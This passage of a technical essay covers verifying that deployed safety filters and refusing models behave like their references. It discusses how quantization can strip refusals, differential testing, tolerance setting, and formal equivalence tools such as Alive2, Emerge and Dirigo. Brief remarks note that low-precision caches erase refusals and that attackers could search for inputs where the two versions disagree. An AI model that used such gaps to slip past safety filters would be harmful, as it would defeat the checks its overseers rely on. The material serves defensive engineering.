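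No setting was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B failed at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2. Specifying "8-bit" was also not enough, because losses varied between 8-bit formats. In vLLM, a widely used inference engine, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values.

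The researchers trace these failures to shared scales, the same problem as in the group of four weights. Suppose one component of the stored vectors ranges over 100 units and another over only 5. A 4-bit grid that covers both has steps of 100 / 15, or about 6.7 units, so the smaller component may always round to the same value. If the model relies on that component to recognise a harmful request, it loses the information it needs, though most other text is unaffected. Giving each component its own scale can then restore most of the refusals. This helps much less if the important information lies in the components with the widest range, in which case the remedy is to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

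A filter uses a compressed cache if it writes its verdict token by token, as *SafeVision* shows, and might use one if it stores its long policy prompt once and reuses it for every message. A classifier that reads a message once and returns a score may never use one. The inference engine controls cache compression, so this setting can change without any change to the filter's files.

### The 99% rule

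MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI systems, lets companies quantize a model as long as it stays accurate enough. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, requires 99% of the accuracy of the 16-bit reference in its Llama 3.1 405B test. Some of its other tests have a stricter version that requires 99.9%. According to AIwire (2025), Miro Hodak, who co-chairs the working group, said that systems could still meet these targets with much lower-precision number formats.

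The rule suits its purpose, which is to stop companies from winning on speed by ruining the model, but it is a very weak test of whether two filters agree. If a reference filter gives the right verdict on 90% of messages, the 99% rule accepts a deployed version that is right on 89.1%. If the two make their errors on different messages, they disagree on 10% + 10.9% = 20.9% of messages. Under the 99.9% rule, the maximum is still 20.1%.

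SafeVision's compressed cache would pass the 99% rule on the main test set, where it keeps 99.2% of the original accuracy, but fail on cigarettes, where it keeps 90.5%. Of the 24 reward-model combinations in Shewale and colleagues' table, 11 would pass the 99% rule, with flip rates from 1.1% to 4.0%. Only the 1-billion-parameter Llama model in NF4 would pass at 99.9%, and it has the highest flip rate of the 11.

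## Differential testing

Differential testing runs the reference and the deployed filter on the same messages, and engineers examine every disagreement. This finds individual flipped decisions that an accuracy rule like MLPerf's can miss. Because the messages need no labels, a computer can check millions of them.

### The procedure

A differential test repeats six steps:

1. Generate or select an input x.
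2. Run both versions on x and record the tokens, scores and verdicts.
3. Compare the results under a rule fixed in advance, such as "the verdicts match and |r(x) − d(x)| ≤ ε". If they agree, return to step 1.
4. If they disagree, shrink x to the smallest input that still causes the same disagreement.
5. Find the cause and correct it.
6. Keep the shrunken input and rerun it after every later change.

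Shrinking, which means cutting a failing input down to the part that causes the disagreement, saves the most human effort. Suppose a German forum post of 256 words contains "Scheiße", and the reference blocks it but a JavaScript port allows it. The test program cuts the post in half, tries each half, and keeps the one on which the two versions still disagree. After eight halvings and at most 16 comparisons, only "Scheiße" is left, and an engineer will probably suspect the "ß" immediately.

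Deleting words from a message to isolate the cause of a disagreement works badly when the cause is rounding in a learned model. Deleting any word changes the score, usually moving it away from the threshold, and the disagreement disappears. In these cases it is better to keep the whole message and compare the internal calculations of the two versions of the filter.

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described the method after using it on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler turns a program's text into machine instructions, so a program should print the same output whichever compiler translated it. Testers could therefore use large random programs whose correct output nobody could predict, and look for a compiler whose result differed from the others'. When one did, McKeeman's system tried 23 kinds of simplification on the program, such as deleting a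 statement or changing a constant to 1. It typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

Many developers disliked the results, and McKeeman quotes a typical complaint about the random tests: "Nobody would do that." The complaint is much weaker for a safety filter, because attackers look for inputs that nobody would normally send. McKeeman also warns that the method suits software with few known faults, because random tests keep finding the same bug until someone fixes it.

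*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs, which found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Adding Csmith's programs to the compilers' existing test suites hardly increased the share of compiler code that the tests ran, yet the programs exposed bugs that those suites had missed. A team that stops testing its filter once every line has run may therefore stop too early.

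The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that it leaves undefined and 52 for which the compiler may choose among several options. Two correct compilers can produce different results for programs that rely on these behaviours, so Csmith avoids generating such programs.

Filters have similar inputs, such as half an emoji or a sequence of bytes that isn't valid text. A filter team can't leave them out of its tests, because an attacker can send them. The team has to decide what the reference should do with invalid text, write that down, and test that behavior like any other.

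### Cedar

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules, such as a rule that interns may not create task lists. An engine reads the rules and allows or denies each request. It denies a request if any "forbid" rule applies or if no "permit" rule does. A rule-based safety filter works in much the same way.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote the main parts of the system twice, once as an executable model in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and once as the production engine in Rust. A test program generates millions of random combinations of rules, data and requests, gives them to both versions, and reports any difference in output.

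The Lean model made a good oracle mainly because people could read it. The part that evaluates rules and reaches decisions is 897 lines, compared with 4,877 in Rust, because the model leaves out optimizations and detailed error messages. The logic that combines the rules into a decision fits in a few lines, so a reviewer can check it against the documentation. The team also proved properties of the model, for example that the order of the rules never affects the decision. The model was fast enough for large-scale testing, with a median of 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10 for the Rust engine.

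| How the team found the bugs | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Trying to prove properties of the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparing Lean and Rust decisions on requests | 6 |
| Comparing the Lean and Rust validators | 4 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code alone | 11 |

The validator checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them, and all four bugs found by proof were in it. One of these bugs made the validator run forever on some inputs. Random testing missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input, but the team found it when they tried to prove that the validator always stops. The property tests needed no model. One printed a rule as text, read it back in, and checked that the result was the same rule.

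At least one of the ten disagreements between Lean and Rust came from a fault in the Lean model, which wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. In an early version of Cedar, the two programs also measured the length of a string differently, and the same problem can occur in filters when they truncate messages. The team eventually removed the string-length feature because it confused users more than it helped them. An oracle can be wrong or ambiguous, so someone has to read each disagreement before changing the deployed version.

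Generating useful inputs took several attempts. When the program chose rules, data and requests independently, most rules referred to things that didn't exist, and the tests mainly exercised error handling. The team therefore generated the data first, then rules and requests to fit it. These tests reached every line of the code, but 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were still just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that to 9.7%.

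Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs their tests missed. Three needed inputs the generators never happened to produce, three needed malformed inputs the generators didn't systematically make, and three were in functions the tests never called. One of the nine was an error in the Rust engine's implementation of a basic operator, the kind of fault the comparison was meant to catch.

A filter team can copy this approach for its blocklist, text clean-up, truncation and prompt template, which a short, readable program can describe. No short program can describe what millions of weights compute, so the best available oracle for a learned model is the original model, run slowly and simply in one stated configuration.

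### Where the test messages come from

A filter accepts any text, so its inputs are far less structured than Cedar's. Each common source of test messages covers only some of those inputs.

| Source | Faults it finds well | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Those that affect many users | Those in rare scripts or in attacks that nobody has tried yet |
| Labelled harmful examples | Lost blocks on known kinds of harm | Wrong blocks, and flips on borderline messages, since the examples are often blatant |
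| Generation from a grammar | Those in text handling, such as unusual Unicode | Those that need natural language, or that the grammar's author didn't foresee |
| Mutation of existing messages | Those a few edits away from a realistic message | Those far from every starting message |
| Search for scores near the threshold | Flips from rounding and quantization | A rule that has stopped working altogether |

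Recorded traffic can reveal differences in normalization only if the team saves the raw bytes. If the service logs messages after normalizing them, both versions receive text that is already normalized. User messages can be private, which may limit how long the team can keep them.

A grammar is a set of rules for building inputs from parts. McKeeman's team attached a probability to each rule and generated C test inputs at seven levels of quality, from random characters to complete programs that print their results. Random characters rarely got past the compiler's first stage. A filter's grammar might combine a request, a script, an accent encoding and a length, so that some messages end just before the truncation limit and others just after it. Whoever writes the grammar also has to avoid TokTier's mistake of generating test strings from the same tables as the code.

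Mutation starts from a real message and changes it slightly. McKeeman added or deleted a random character or word. For a filter, useful changes include replacing a letter with a look-alike, splitting an accented letter into a letter and an accent, and inserting text that resembles a template marker. Past bugs make good starting points, and McKeeman recommends turning each bug report into a family of similar tests.

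To find messages near the threshold, a program can start with one message that the reference blocks and one that it allows, and turn the first into the second one word at a time. If this takes 16 steps, a binary search needs to score four of the intermediate messages to find two neighbouring messages with different verdicts. Their scores may be some way from the threshold, since a single word can change a score a lot, but repeating the search from many pairs will produce some close cases. Flips are much more common among these messages than in ordinary traffic, so the team can't use them to estimate the filter's flip rate.

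A program can also search for disagreement directly by making small edits to a message and keeping those that widen the gap between the two versions' scores. This search can find large faults far from the threshold, and it resembles what an attacker with access to both versions would do.

Tests should vary a filter's settings as well as the content it checks, including the threshold, the length limit, the batch size and the server's language setting. When McKeeman's team began generating random compiler options, the first test showed that one compiler couldn't compile its own header files.

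### Setting the tolerance

The comparison rule needs a tolerance for rounding differences. McKeeman's team ignored them by printing only a few significant digits. This would work poorly for a filter, because 0.4996 and 0.5004 both print as 0.500 but lie on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.5.

A better starting point is to measure how much the reference's own scores vary. Suppose a team is willing to run the reference on either of two types of GPU, in batches of 1 to 32. It picks one of these configurations as the official one, scores 10,000 messages in it, and then scores the same messages in the others. If the largest difference from the official scores is 0.004, the deployed version's scores must also stay within 0.004 of the official ones. Variation that the team already accepts can't explain a larger difference.

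Checking only the largest difference can miss faults. If the reference's configurations typically differ by 0.0001 in either direction, a deployed version that scores every message 0.003 too low is clearly faulty but would still pass. The team should also compare the typical size and average direction of the differences. Because the maximum tends to grow with the number of comparisons, the reference-to-reference and deployed-to-reference measurements should use the same messages and the same number of runs.

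This method fails if the reference is unstable. The largest shifts in Kasa and colleagues' bf16 tests, for example, would lead to a tolerance so wide that almost any filter would pass. The team would first have to stabilize the reference, for example by running it in fp32. The method also doesn't suit most quantized filters, because quantization usually changes the scores by more than the reference itself varies, so a quantized filter needs a limit on flips instead.

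Even a well-chosen tolerance doesn't protect verdicts. In the invented example below, the tolerance is 0.004 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Reference score | Deployed score | Difference | Reference verdict | Deployed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.002 | allow | allow |
| 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.003 | allow | block |
| 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.003 | block | allow |
| 0.870 | 0.868 | 0.002 | block | block |

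All four scores are within the tolerance, but two verdicts flip. The test therefore needs a separate rule for verdicts that takes the reference's stability into account. If the permitted configurations disagree about a message, the reference has no single verdict, and a flip on that message is not evidence of a fault in the deployed version. If every permitted configuration blocks a message and the deployed version allows it, the team has to explain the flip, however small the difference in score. The team should also report how many messages had no stable verdict, because an attacker can benefit from those too.

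### One model in four languages

A tiny numerical difference can become a visible one, as it did in AllotNet, a small model that ranks households for humanitarian aid. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) compared Python, Java, C and Rust versions of the model on six machines. The first eight test cases, with a tolerance of 0.0001 for most values, revealed no numerical fault. Nowak then added 2,000 cases, and the C version failed 42 of them.

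On Arm processors, the C compiler had used the same combined multiply-and-add instruction that caused the mismatch in the helicopter weight estimator. This changed the last binary digit of the deprivation score. The model then looks up that score in a table of 2,001 values to get a percentile, and 529 of the 2,000 households had scores that tied exactly with a value in the table. For some of them, the change moved the percentile by one or two steps of 0.0005, each five times the tolerance. None of the first eight cases contained a tie.

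After Nowak turned the instruction off, all four versions passed every case. In a later comparison of 87.9 million values, the largest difference from the Python version was about one trillionth.

A filter's decision also changes abruptly at its threshold. If a filter rounds its scores to two decimals and its threshold is 0.50, many messages will score exactly 0.50. A reference that blocks scores at or above the threshold will block these messages, but a port that blocks only scores above it will allow them. Test messages should include some that score exactly at the threshold.

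The comparison also exposed a mistake in the testing. Four sets of results disagreed at first because someone had rebuilt the Python program from newer source code partway through the tests. A team can catch this by storing a hash of both versions with every result.

Nowak also reports a tolerance that changed after the results were known. The rank correlation between the predictions of a 4-bit version of the model and those of the full-precision version had to be at least 0.95. For one predicted outcome, it was only 0.77. A later run with identical measurements passed because the required value for that outcome had been lowered to 0.70. Nowak says that readers who prefer the original limit should record a failure. If a safety filter's tolerance were changed this way, "passed" would mean almost nothing unless the report gave both limits.

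### Finding the cause

When two scores differ by too much, engineers can find the cause faster by comparing the stages of the calculation in order, because the scores themselves contain little information about it.

Engineers should compare the tokens first, because the comparison is exact and takes little compute. If the tokens differ, the values computed from them will usually differ too, so there is no point comparing those. Instead, they work backwards through the completed template, the cleaned text and the raw bytes until the deployed filter and the reference match. The fault is in the step immediately after the matching stage. If the tokens are identical, engineers should check the position numbers and padding in the same way.

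The next comparison is between the outputs of the model's layers. The figures below are for an invented filter with 12 layers.

| Stage | Difference between the versions |
|---|---|
| Tokens | none |
| Output of layer 1 | 0.001% |
| Output of layer 4 | 0.003% |
| Output of layer 5 | 8% |
| Output of layer 12 | 11% |
| Score | 0.62 against 0.47 |

The jump at layer 5 suggests the fault is there. To confirm this, the engineers save the reference's output from layer 4 and feed it to layer 5 in both versions. If the results still differ by about 8%, layer 5 is at fault, and they can repeat the process for the operations inside it. If the difference had grown slowly through all 12 layers, the likely cause would be lower precision, and there might be no single step to repair.

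The last step is to compare the scores. If the final layers match but the scores don't, the fault must be in the short piece of code that turns the model's output into a score. That code may read the wrong label, for example, or the output for a padding token.

Developers of some new inference engines have completed only the first part of this process. In *MemVanta*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2026) present an engine that runs compressed language models in less memory. They have tests for its tokenizers, but say a mature release should also compare layer outputs and set tolerances for the model's raw scores. A team that adopts such an engine for a filter would have to add those checks itself.

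### Bugs in machine-learning software

The libraries that run neural networks have also produced different results from the same model. *CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) tested three of them, TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano, by comparing their results with each other on 30 trained models and 11 datasets. The datasets' labels couldn't serve as the oracle because, as Pham and colleagues point out in their slides, even a correctly implemented model gives some wrong answers.

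*CRADLE* (2019) reports 12 bugs and 104 distinct inconsistencies. For all 104, the software traced how the inconsistency spread through the calculation and highlighted functions related to the cause. The gap between the bug and inconsistency counts is a reason not to estimate how many faults a filter has by counting inconsistencies.

Companies often use a deep-learning compiler to convert a finished model into a faster version for a particular chip. The compiler first translates the model from an exchange format, commonly ONNX, into its own internal format. It then rewrites the calculation to run faster, for instance by merging two operations into one. Either stage can introduce faults, but those from the rewriting stage are generally harder to identify.

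*NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this software by generating small random networks, compiling them, and comparing their outputs with those of a reference implementation. In seven months it found 72 new bugs in the widely used TVM, TensorRT, ONNXRuntime and PyTorch. Developers had confirmed 58 of them and fixed 51 by the time of the paper. The total includes crashes as well as wrong results but excludes small floating-point differences, so it doesn't measure how often rounding alone would change a filter's verdict.

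Random numbers were poor test inputs. With PyTorch's default weights, 56.8% of networks with 20 operations produced infinity or "not a number" somewhere in the calculation. Correct programs can treat these values differently, which causes false alarms. The values can also hide a bug, because two different numbers may both grow to infinity in a later operation. Liu and colleagues used a gradient-based search, which repeatedly adjusts the inputs and weights in the direction that removes the invalid values. It found usable inputs and weights for 98% of the networks.

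A filter team can't discard invalid values, because the filter might produce them in service. The team also has to write the comparison carefully, because any > or ≤ comparison with "not a number" is false. A test that reports a failure when |r(x) − d(x)| > ε will therefore miss every invalid score, but one that reports a failure unless |r(x) − d(x)| ≤ ε will catch them.

Some bugs appeared only with particular array sizes. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network crashed TVM's compiler when one of its arrays had 48 columns but not when the array had a single element. A filter team tests only one network, so it doesn't need to generate others, but that network's array sizes vary with message length and batch size. Tests on short messages alone could miss a fault that affects long ones.

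### Code translated by a language model

A team can also ask a language model to port its filter. The compiler will reject some bad translations, but a translation that compiles can still do the wrong thing. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a small model (4 billion parameters) translates C programs into Rust. For each of 300 programs, they generated test inputs with a fuzzer, a program that mutates inputs to reach new parts of the code, and compared the outputs of the original and the translation.

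Zhou and colleagues' best method checks the code with the Rust compiler while the model is still writing it. With this method, 246 of the 300 translations compiled, but only 10.2% of those matched the original on every test. On average, the translations that compiled gave the right output on about 27% of their test inputs. With a simpler method, 217 translations compiled, and 13.0% of those passed every test. The number of fully correct programs did not differ significantly between the methods, so the extra compiler checks made the code more likely to compile but not more likely to be correct.

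Current leading models are far more capable than the one in this experiment, so their translations should fail much less often. That makes differential testing more important in one respect, because an error on one input in a million is harder to notice than an error on most inputs. The team should also not have the model that wrote the translation write all of the tests, since it could make the same mistaken assumption in both.

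### Faults that both versions share

If both versions make the same mistake, their outputs agree and differential testing misses it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for one of Csmith's programs. They suggest this is because each compiler uses its own internal representation of programs. They contrast this with an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently from the same specification shared a substantial number of errors.

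The deployed and reference versions of a filter are much less independent than two unrelated compilers. They usually share the model's weights and the policy, and often the tokenizer library. If that library mishandles a writing system, both versions will misread it in the same way, which makes the filter less accurate but doesn't make the two versions differ.

However, a shared test program can hide a difference between the versions. If it tokenizes each message once and passes the tokens to both models, it never runs the deployed version's tokenizer, and the test could pass even if that tokenizer were broken. The test program should send the same raw bytes to each version through the entry point that real requests use.

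Property tests like Cedar's can find some shared faults because they don't depend on a second version. For example, a team can check that changing a message to capital letters never gets it past the blocklist, or that a message's verdict stays the same when other messages are added to the batch. Hand-picked messages with known answers, like those in the tests of Frost's streaming filter, can also reveal some shared faults.

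## Translation validation and proofs of equivalence

A proof of equivalence covers every input at once, as Frost's induction does for the streaming filter, so it can rule out disagreements on messages that differential testing didn't cover. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the code, and for learned filters that model usually leaves out rounding.

### Checking each translation

One way to trust a compiler is to prove that it translates every program correctly. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998) object in *Translation Validation* that such a proof is extremely complex and must be redone after even a minor change to the compiler, so developers stop improving the compiler.

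In translation validation, an analyzer compares the source program with the output after every run of the compiler. It produces either a proof that the output is correct or a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. A second, much simpler program then checks the proof, so a mistake in the analyzer can't let a bad translation through unnoticed.

The method doesn't depend on how the translation was produced, so a filter team could use it on a port written by an engineer or a language model.

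### A four-line rule translated twice

Suppose the reference contains the rule below. The score is a whole number from 0 to 255, stored in 8 bits, and `strict` is 1 for children's accounts and 0 for everyone else.

```
limit = 50
if strict == 1: limit = limit - 10
if score >= limit: return block
return allow
```

Two compilers each turn this into a single comparison:

- Version A blocks if `score > 49 - 10 * strict`.
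- Version B blocks if `score + 10 * strict >= 50`.

The analyzer first writes each program as a formula. The reference blocks if `strict` is 0 and the score is at least 50, or if `strict` is 1 and the score is at least 40. The formulas have to model 8-bit arithmetic, in which sums wrap around at 256, so 250 + 10 gives 4.

Next, the analyzer relates the states of the two programs. The reference has a variable called `limit` that neither translation has, so a line-by-line comparison would fail. For this rule, both programs only need to start with the same score and setting and end with the same verdict.

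Programs with loops need more comparison points. Pnueli and colleagues give the example of a small program that counts down from an input and is translated into C. One step of the source takes several C statements, and the variables of the two programs agree at only one place in the C loop. The analyzer compares them there and must prove that if they agree on one pass through the loop, they also agree on the next.

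Finally, the analyzer uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for a score and setting for which the verdicts differ. For version A, the solver proves that none exist, so A matches the reference on every input. For version B, it might return a score of 250 with `strict` set to 1. The reference blocks this message, but B computes 4 and allows it.

B is also correct if scores never exceed 100, and the team can add that limit as an assumption. Someone then has to make sure that no other code uses 255 to mark a failed calculation. The proof for A also assumes that scores are whole numbers. A would block a score of 49.5, which the reference allows.

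This rule has only 512 possible inputs, so a computer could try them all. A solver is worthwhile when a rule compares, say, two 64-bit numbers, which have too many combinations to try.

### What Alive2 found in a working compiler

A filter ported to Rust will normally be compiled with LLVM, an open-source compiler that also processes C, C++ and Swift. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that compares LLVM's code for a function before and after optimization and uses a solver to search for an input on which the optimized code behaves incorrectly.

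Alive2 checks refinement, a slightly weaker relation than equality. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code in allowed ways. If the original code permits several results for an input, the optimized code may produce fewer of them but can't add new ones. For code that permits only one result per input, refinement and equality are the same.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, which has about 36,000 functions that exercise optimizations. They found 121 violations, although 15 of these came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that were supposed to fail. They reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by the time of the paper. LLVM's ordinary tests had missed these bugs because those tests only compare the optimized code with the text a developer expected.

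One faulty optimization changed the order in which a program added four 8-bit numbers. The original additions were marked with a guarantee that no running total would leave the range from −128 to 127. Adding 100, −100, 100 and −100 from left to right satisfies that guarantee. The optimized code kept the guarantee but added the first and third numbers together, which gives 200, and LLVM treats the result of an addition that violates the guarantee as meaningless.

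Another optimization removed an addition of zero. Floating-point arithmetic has both a positive and a negative zero, and adding +0 to −0 gives +0, so the shorter code could return −0 where the original returned +0. A filter's threshold treats the two zeros as equal, so its verdict wouldn't change, but a test for identical bits would fail.

Alive2 could prove much less about whole applications. When LLVM compiled the database SQLite, batches of optimizations altered functions about 12,200 times. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct, or 19%, and found 38 violations. It ran out of time on 2,102 and couldn't handle features in 7,543. In the experiments on applications, raising the time limit per query from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

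Loops are a particular problem for filters. Alive2 checks each loop only up to a chosen number of iterations, so it can miss a fault that appears later. In a test on 36 known LLVM bugs, it missed seven, one of which needed about 65,000 iterations to appear. If a filter's code loops over the characters of a message, a check limited to 32 iterations covers only the first 32 characters. Covering messages of any length requires a proof by induction.

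The solver can also be wrong. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3, the solver they used, that could make it give wrong answers. A solver's proof is still much stronger evidence than a test, but it depends on the solver being correct and on the formulas describing the programming language accurately.

### Comparing whole models

A learned filter is mostly one long calculation, which software can represent as a computation graph. Each node is an operation on tensors (arrays of numbers), such as a matrix multiplication. Two graphs can look very different and still compute the same function.

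Most proofs about these graphs treat the numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, so the order of addition makes no difference and ordinary algebra applies. Without this simplification, almost every optimized version would count as wrong, because optimizations usually reorder additions.

Compilers change graphs with general rewrite rules, such as that transposing a matrix twice leaves it unchanged. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves such rules for tensors with any number of dimensions and any size. It first establishes a limit on the number of dimensions such that the rule holds in all cases if it holds in every case up to the limit. A solver can then check those cases.

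Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare complete models as implemented in Hugging Face's transformers, the reference in the study of inference engines above, and in vLLM, a library built for speed. Their system, Emerge, first matches the inputs and weights of the two computation graphs. If both graphs apply the same operation to matching inputs, Emerge matches the outputs too, and it continues this way through the graphs.

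Where the operations differ, Emerge runs both models and looks for intermediate results that agree numerically. It then proposes a general rule that would explain the agreement. For GPT-2, the rule had to account for one library storing a weight matrix transposed and using a different operation to compensate. Emerge checks each new rule with a solver if the operations are simple enough, and otherwise tests it on random inputs.

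Emerge matched the outputs of all five models in the main test. The smallest, a version of GPT-2, took 11 seconds, and a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters took 350 seconds. The comparisons used 86 instances of rules, of which the solver proved 64. Emerge only tested the other 22, many of them for attention, so its result for a whole model rests on both proofs and tests.

Emerge also found eight previously unreported bugs. In one, vLLM left out a scaling step that an early Qwen model applies to long inputs. A filter built on that model would match its reference on every short message but could differ on long ones. Emerge can miss such faults too, because it examines only the calculations its sample inputs trigger. Two of the three known bugs it missed were in branches that its inputs never reached.

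Large models add another risk because they run on several chips that must exchange partial results. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, a system that compares a single-chip version of a model with its distributed version. Scalify checked Llama-3.1-405B, spread over 32 processor cores, in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core computer.

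Scalify can do this because the number of operations in a graph doesn't grow with the size of the tensors. It also reuses its result for one layer when a later layer has the same structure. Zulkifli and colleagues say that an earlier system, which reasons about individual tensor elements, takes days on the same model.

Scalify found 17 of 19 bugs recreated from real projects. In several of these, the software never added up the chips' partial results. The two bugs it missed arose outside the graph. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's software. People wrote its rules by hand, so it can fail to verify a correct model if no rule covers a legitimate change. Scalify's check of Llama-3.1-405B, which is far larger than most safety filters, suggests size alone no longer prevents this kind of verification.

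### Looking inside GPU routines

A graph comparison often treats a GPU routine, or kernel, as a single named operation, so the graphs can match even if a kernel contains a fault. Engineers, and increasingly language models, rewrite kernels for speed, which can introduce such faults.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) presents Volta, which runs two GPU routines on symbols instead of numbers. Each output becomes a formula in the inputs, and Volta uses algebra to decide whether the two formulas are equal. It handled matrix multiplication, convolution and several versions of attention in under three minutes each.

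Volta also reports data races, in which the result depends on which GPU thread acts first. A well-known NVIDIA tutorial gives seven versions of one routine, and Volta found races in the last three, which rely on behaviour NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Such a fault could stay hidden on the test machine and appear on a newer GPU.

Volta compares one group of threads in each routine and assumes that the other groups behave the same way. It doesn't support square roots, which the normalization steps in most language models use, so it can't yet cover every routine in a typical filter.

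In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 programs in which an AI system had replaced parts of a short PyTorch calculation with faster GPU code. All of them had passed a differential test on random inputs, but the researchers' system, Dirigo, found real bugs in 600 (8.6%).

One faulty program was supposed to add 64 numbers in each column but left out half of them. The next operation, GELU, returns almost zero for any strongly negative input. With random test data, both the correct and the incomplete sums were strongly negative, so the faulty program returned nearly the same values as the correct one. In a simulation of 400,000 output positions, the largest difference was 0.0005, and the test allowed 0.01. More random tests of the same kind would have been very unlikely to reveal the bug.

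Dirigo takes one position in the output and uses a solver to check whether the two programs agree there for every possible input. In the example, it obtains one formula with 64 terms and another with 32, and the solver easily finds inputs for which they differ. Checking individual positions works well because a programming mistake usually affects most of the output. Of the 226 bugs Dirigo found this way, 218 showed up at the first position it checked.

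Finding a bug takes much less time than proving that there isn't one. Dirigo found 97.3% of the bugs within two minutes. It checked every output position for 1,646 programs, but Biberstein and colleagues estimate that checking some of the others this way would take up to seven years. Another 1,872 programs broke Dirigo's assumptions or used features it doesn't support.

| System | What it compares | Size | Time |
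|---|---|---|---|
| Emerge | One model in two libraries | up to 12 billion parameters | 11 to 350 seconds |
| Scalify | One chip against many | up to 405 billion parameters | 48 seconds to about 3 minutes |
| Volta | Two GPU routines | one group of up to 512 threads | under 3 minutes |
| Dirigo | A short PyTorch program and its faster version | usually about 100 lines | 2 minutes for most bugs, up to 7 years for a full proof |

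### Equal formulas, different scores

Volta proves that two ways of calculating softmax are equal. Softmax turns a model's logits into probabilities. For logits a and b, the simple method computes

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The usual method first subtracts the larger logit, m, from both:

eᵃ⁻ᵐ / (eᵃ⁻ᵐ + eᵇ⁻ᵐ)

Softmax can be computed directly, or after subtracting the largest logit, m, from every logit. The subtraction multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁻ᵐ, which cancels, so the two methods are equal over the real numbers. Suppose a filter's logits are 100 for "block" and 98 for "allow". The second method gives a block probability of 0.88. In fp32, however, e¹⁰⁰ is too large to store and becomes infinity, so the first method divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". A filter that doesn't check for invalid scores could then allow the message, despite a valid proof that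 the two methods are equal over the real numbers.

Most rounding differences are much smaller than this, but a proof over real numbers doesn't limit how large they can be. Driscoll and colleagues say that optimized routines almost never match the original bit for bit, and Biberstein and colleagues put precision errors outside the scope of their work. After such a proof, a filter team still has to measure how much the deployed filter's scores differ from the reference's.

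The team should also read the list of approximations that a tool accepts. In its main experiments, Dirigo treats the exact GELU function and a common approximation as equal, while Zhan and colleagues list the same substitution, in vLLM's version of Gemma, as a known bug. Either choice can be reasonable, but a filter whose reference uses the exact function needs a check that rejects the approximation.

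### Proofs about compressed networks

A quantized filter has different weights from its reference, so it computes a different function even with exact arithmetic. A proof can therefore only show that the two functions stay close enough.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs agree within a tolerance, and top-1 equivalent if they give the highest score to the same label. Each property must hold for every input in a stated set. *CEG4N* (2022) applies top-1 equivalence to a network and its quantized version.

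Equivalence between neural networks is hard to prove, even for simple networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that finding an input on which two such networks choose different labels is NP-complete. Proving that no such input exists is the complementary problem and is just as hard. No known method is fast for every pair of networks, although particular pairs may be easy.

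The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and for any one combination of these states, both networks are linear and easy to compare. One pair of networks in the 2021 paper takes 64-pixel images of handwritten digits as input and has 84 ReLU units in total. That allows up to 2⁸⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10²⁵, though a good method can exclude most of them. A BERT classifier has tens of thousands of comparable units for every token and also uses attention.

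A quicker approach is to calculate a limit on the difference, layer by layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by weights W in the reference, and x′ by W′ in the deployed version. The outputs differ by

W′x′ − Wx = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the error from this layer's weights. A ReLU unit can't increase the difference between two numbers, so the calculation can continue through the network. Tracking the difference directly gives a much tighter bound than calculating each network's output range and subtracting one from the other.

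### Why worst-case limits are loose

Even for a single layer, the limit can be far larger than any difference that occurs in practice. For example, a score might be the sum of 1,000 inputs, each between −1 and 1 and multiplied by a weight that quantization has changed by at most 0.004. The score can then change by up to 1,000 × 0.004 = 4, but only if every weight error has its maximum size and every input is 1 or −1, with the sign that makes the errors add up.

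To estimate the typical movement, suppose that the errors are independent and uniform between −0.004 and 0.004, and that the inputs have a root-mean-square size of 0.5. The standard deviation of each error is 0.004/√3, or about 0.0023. Multiplying by 0.5 gives about 0.00115 per term. Independent terms partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number:

0.00115 × √1,000 ≈ 0.04

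The guaranteed limit is about 100 times the typical movement. If a message's score is 0.5 above the threshold, a flip is extremely unlikely under these assumptions, but the proof can't exclude it.

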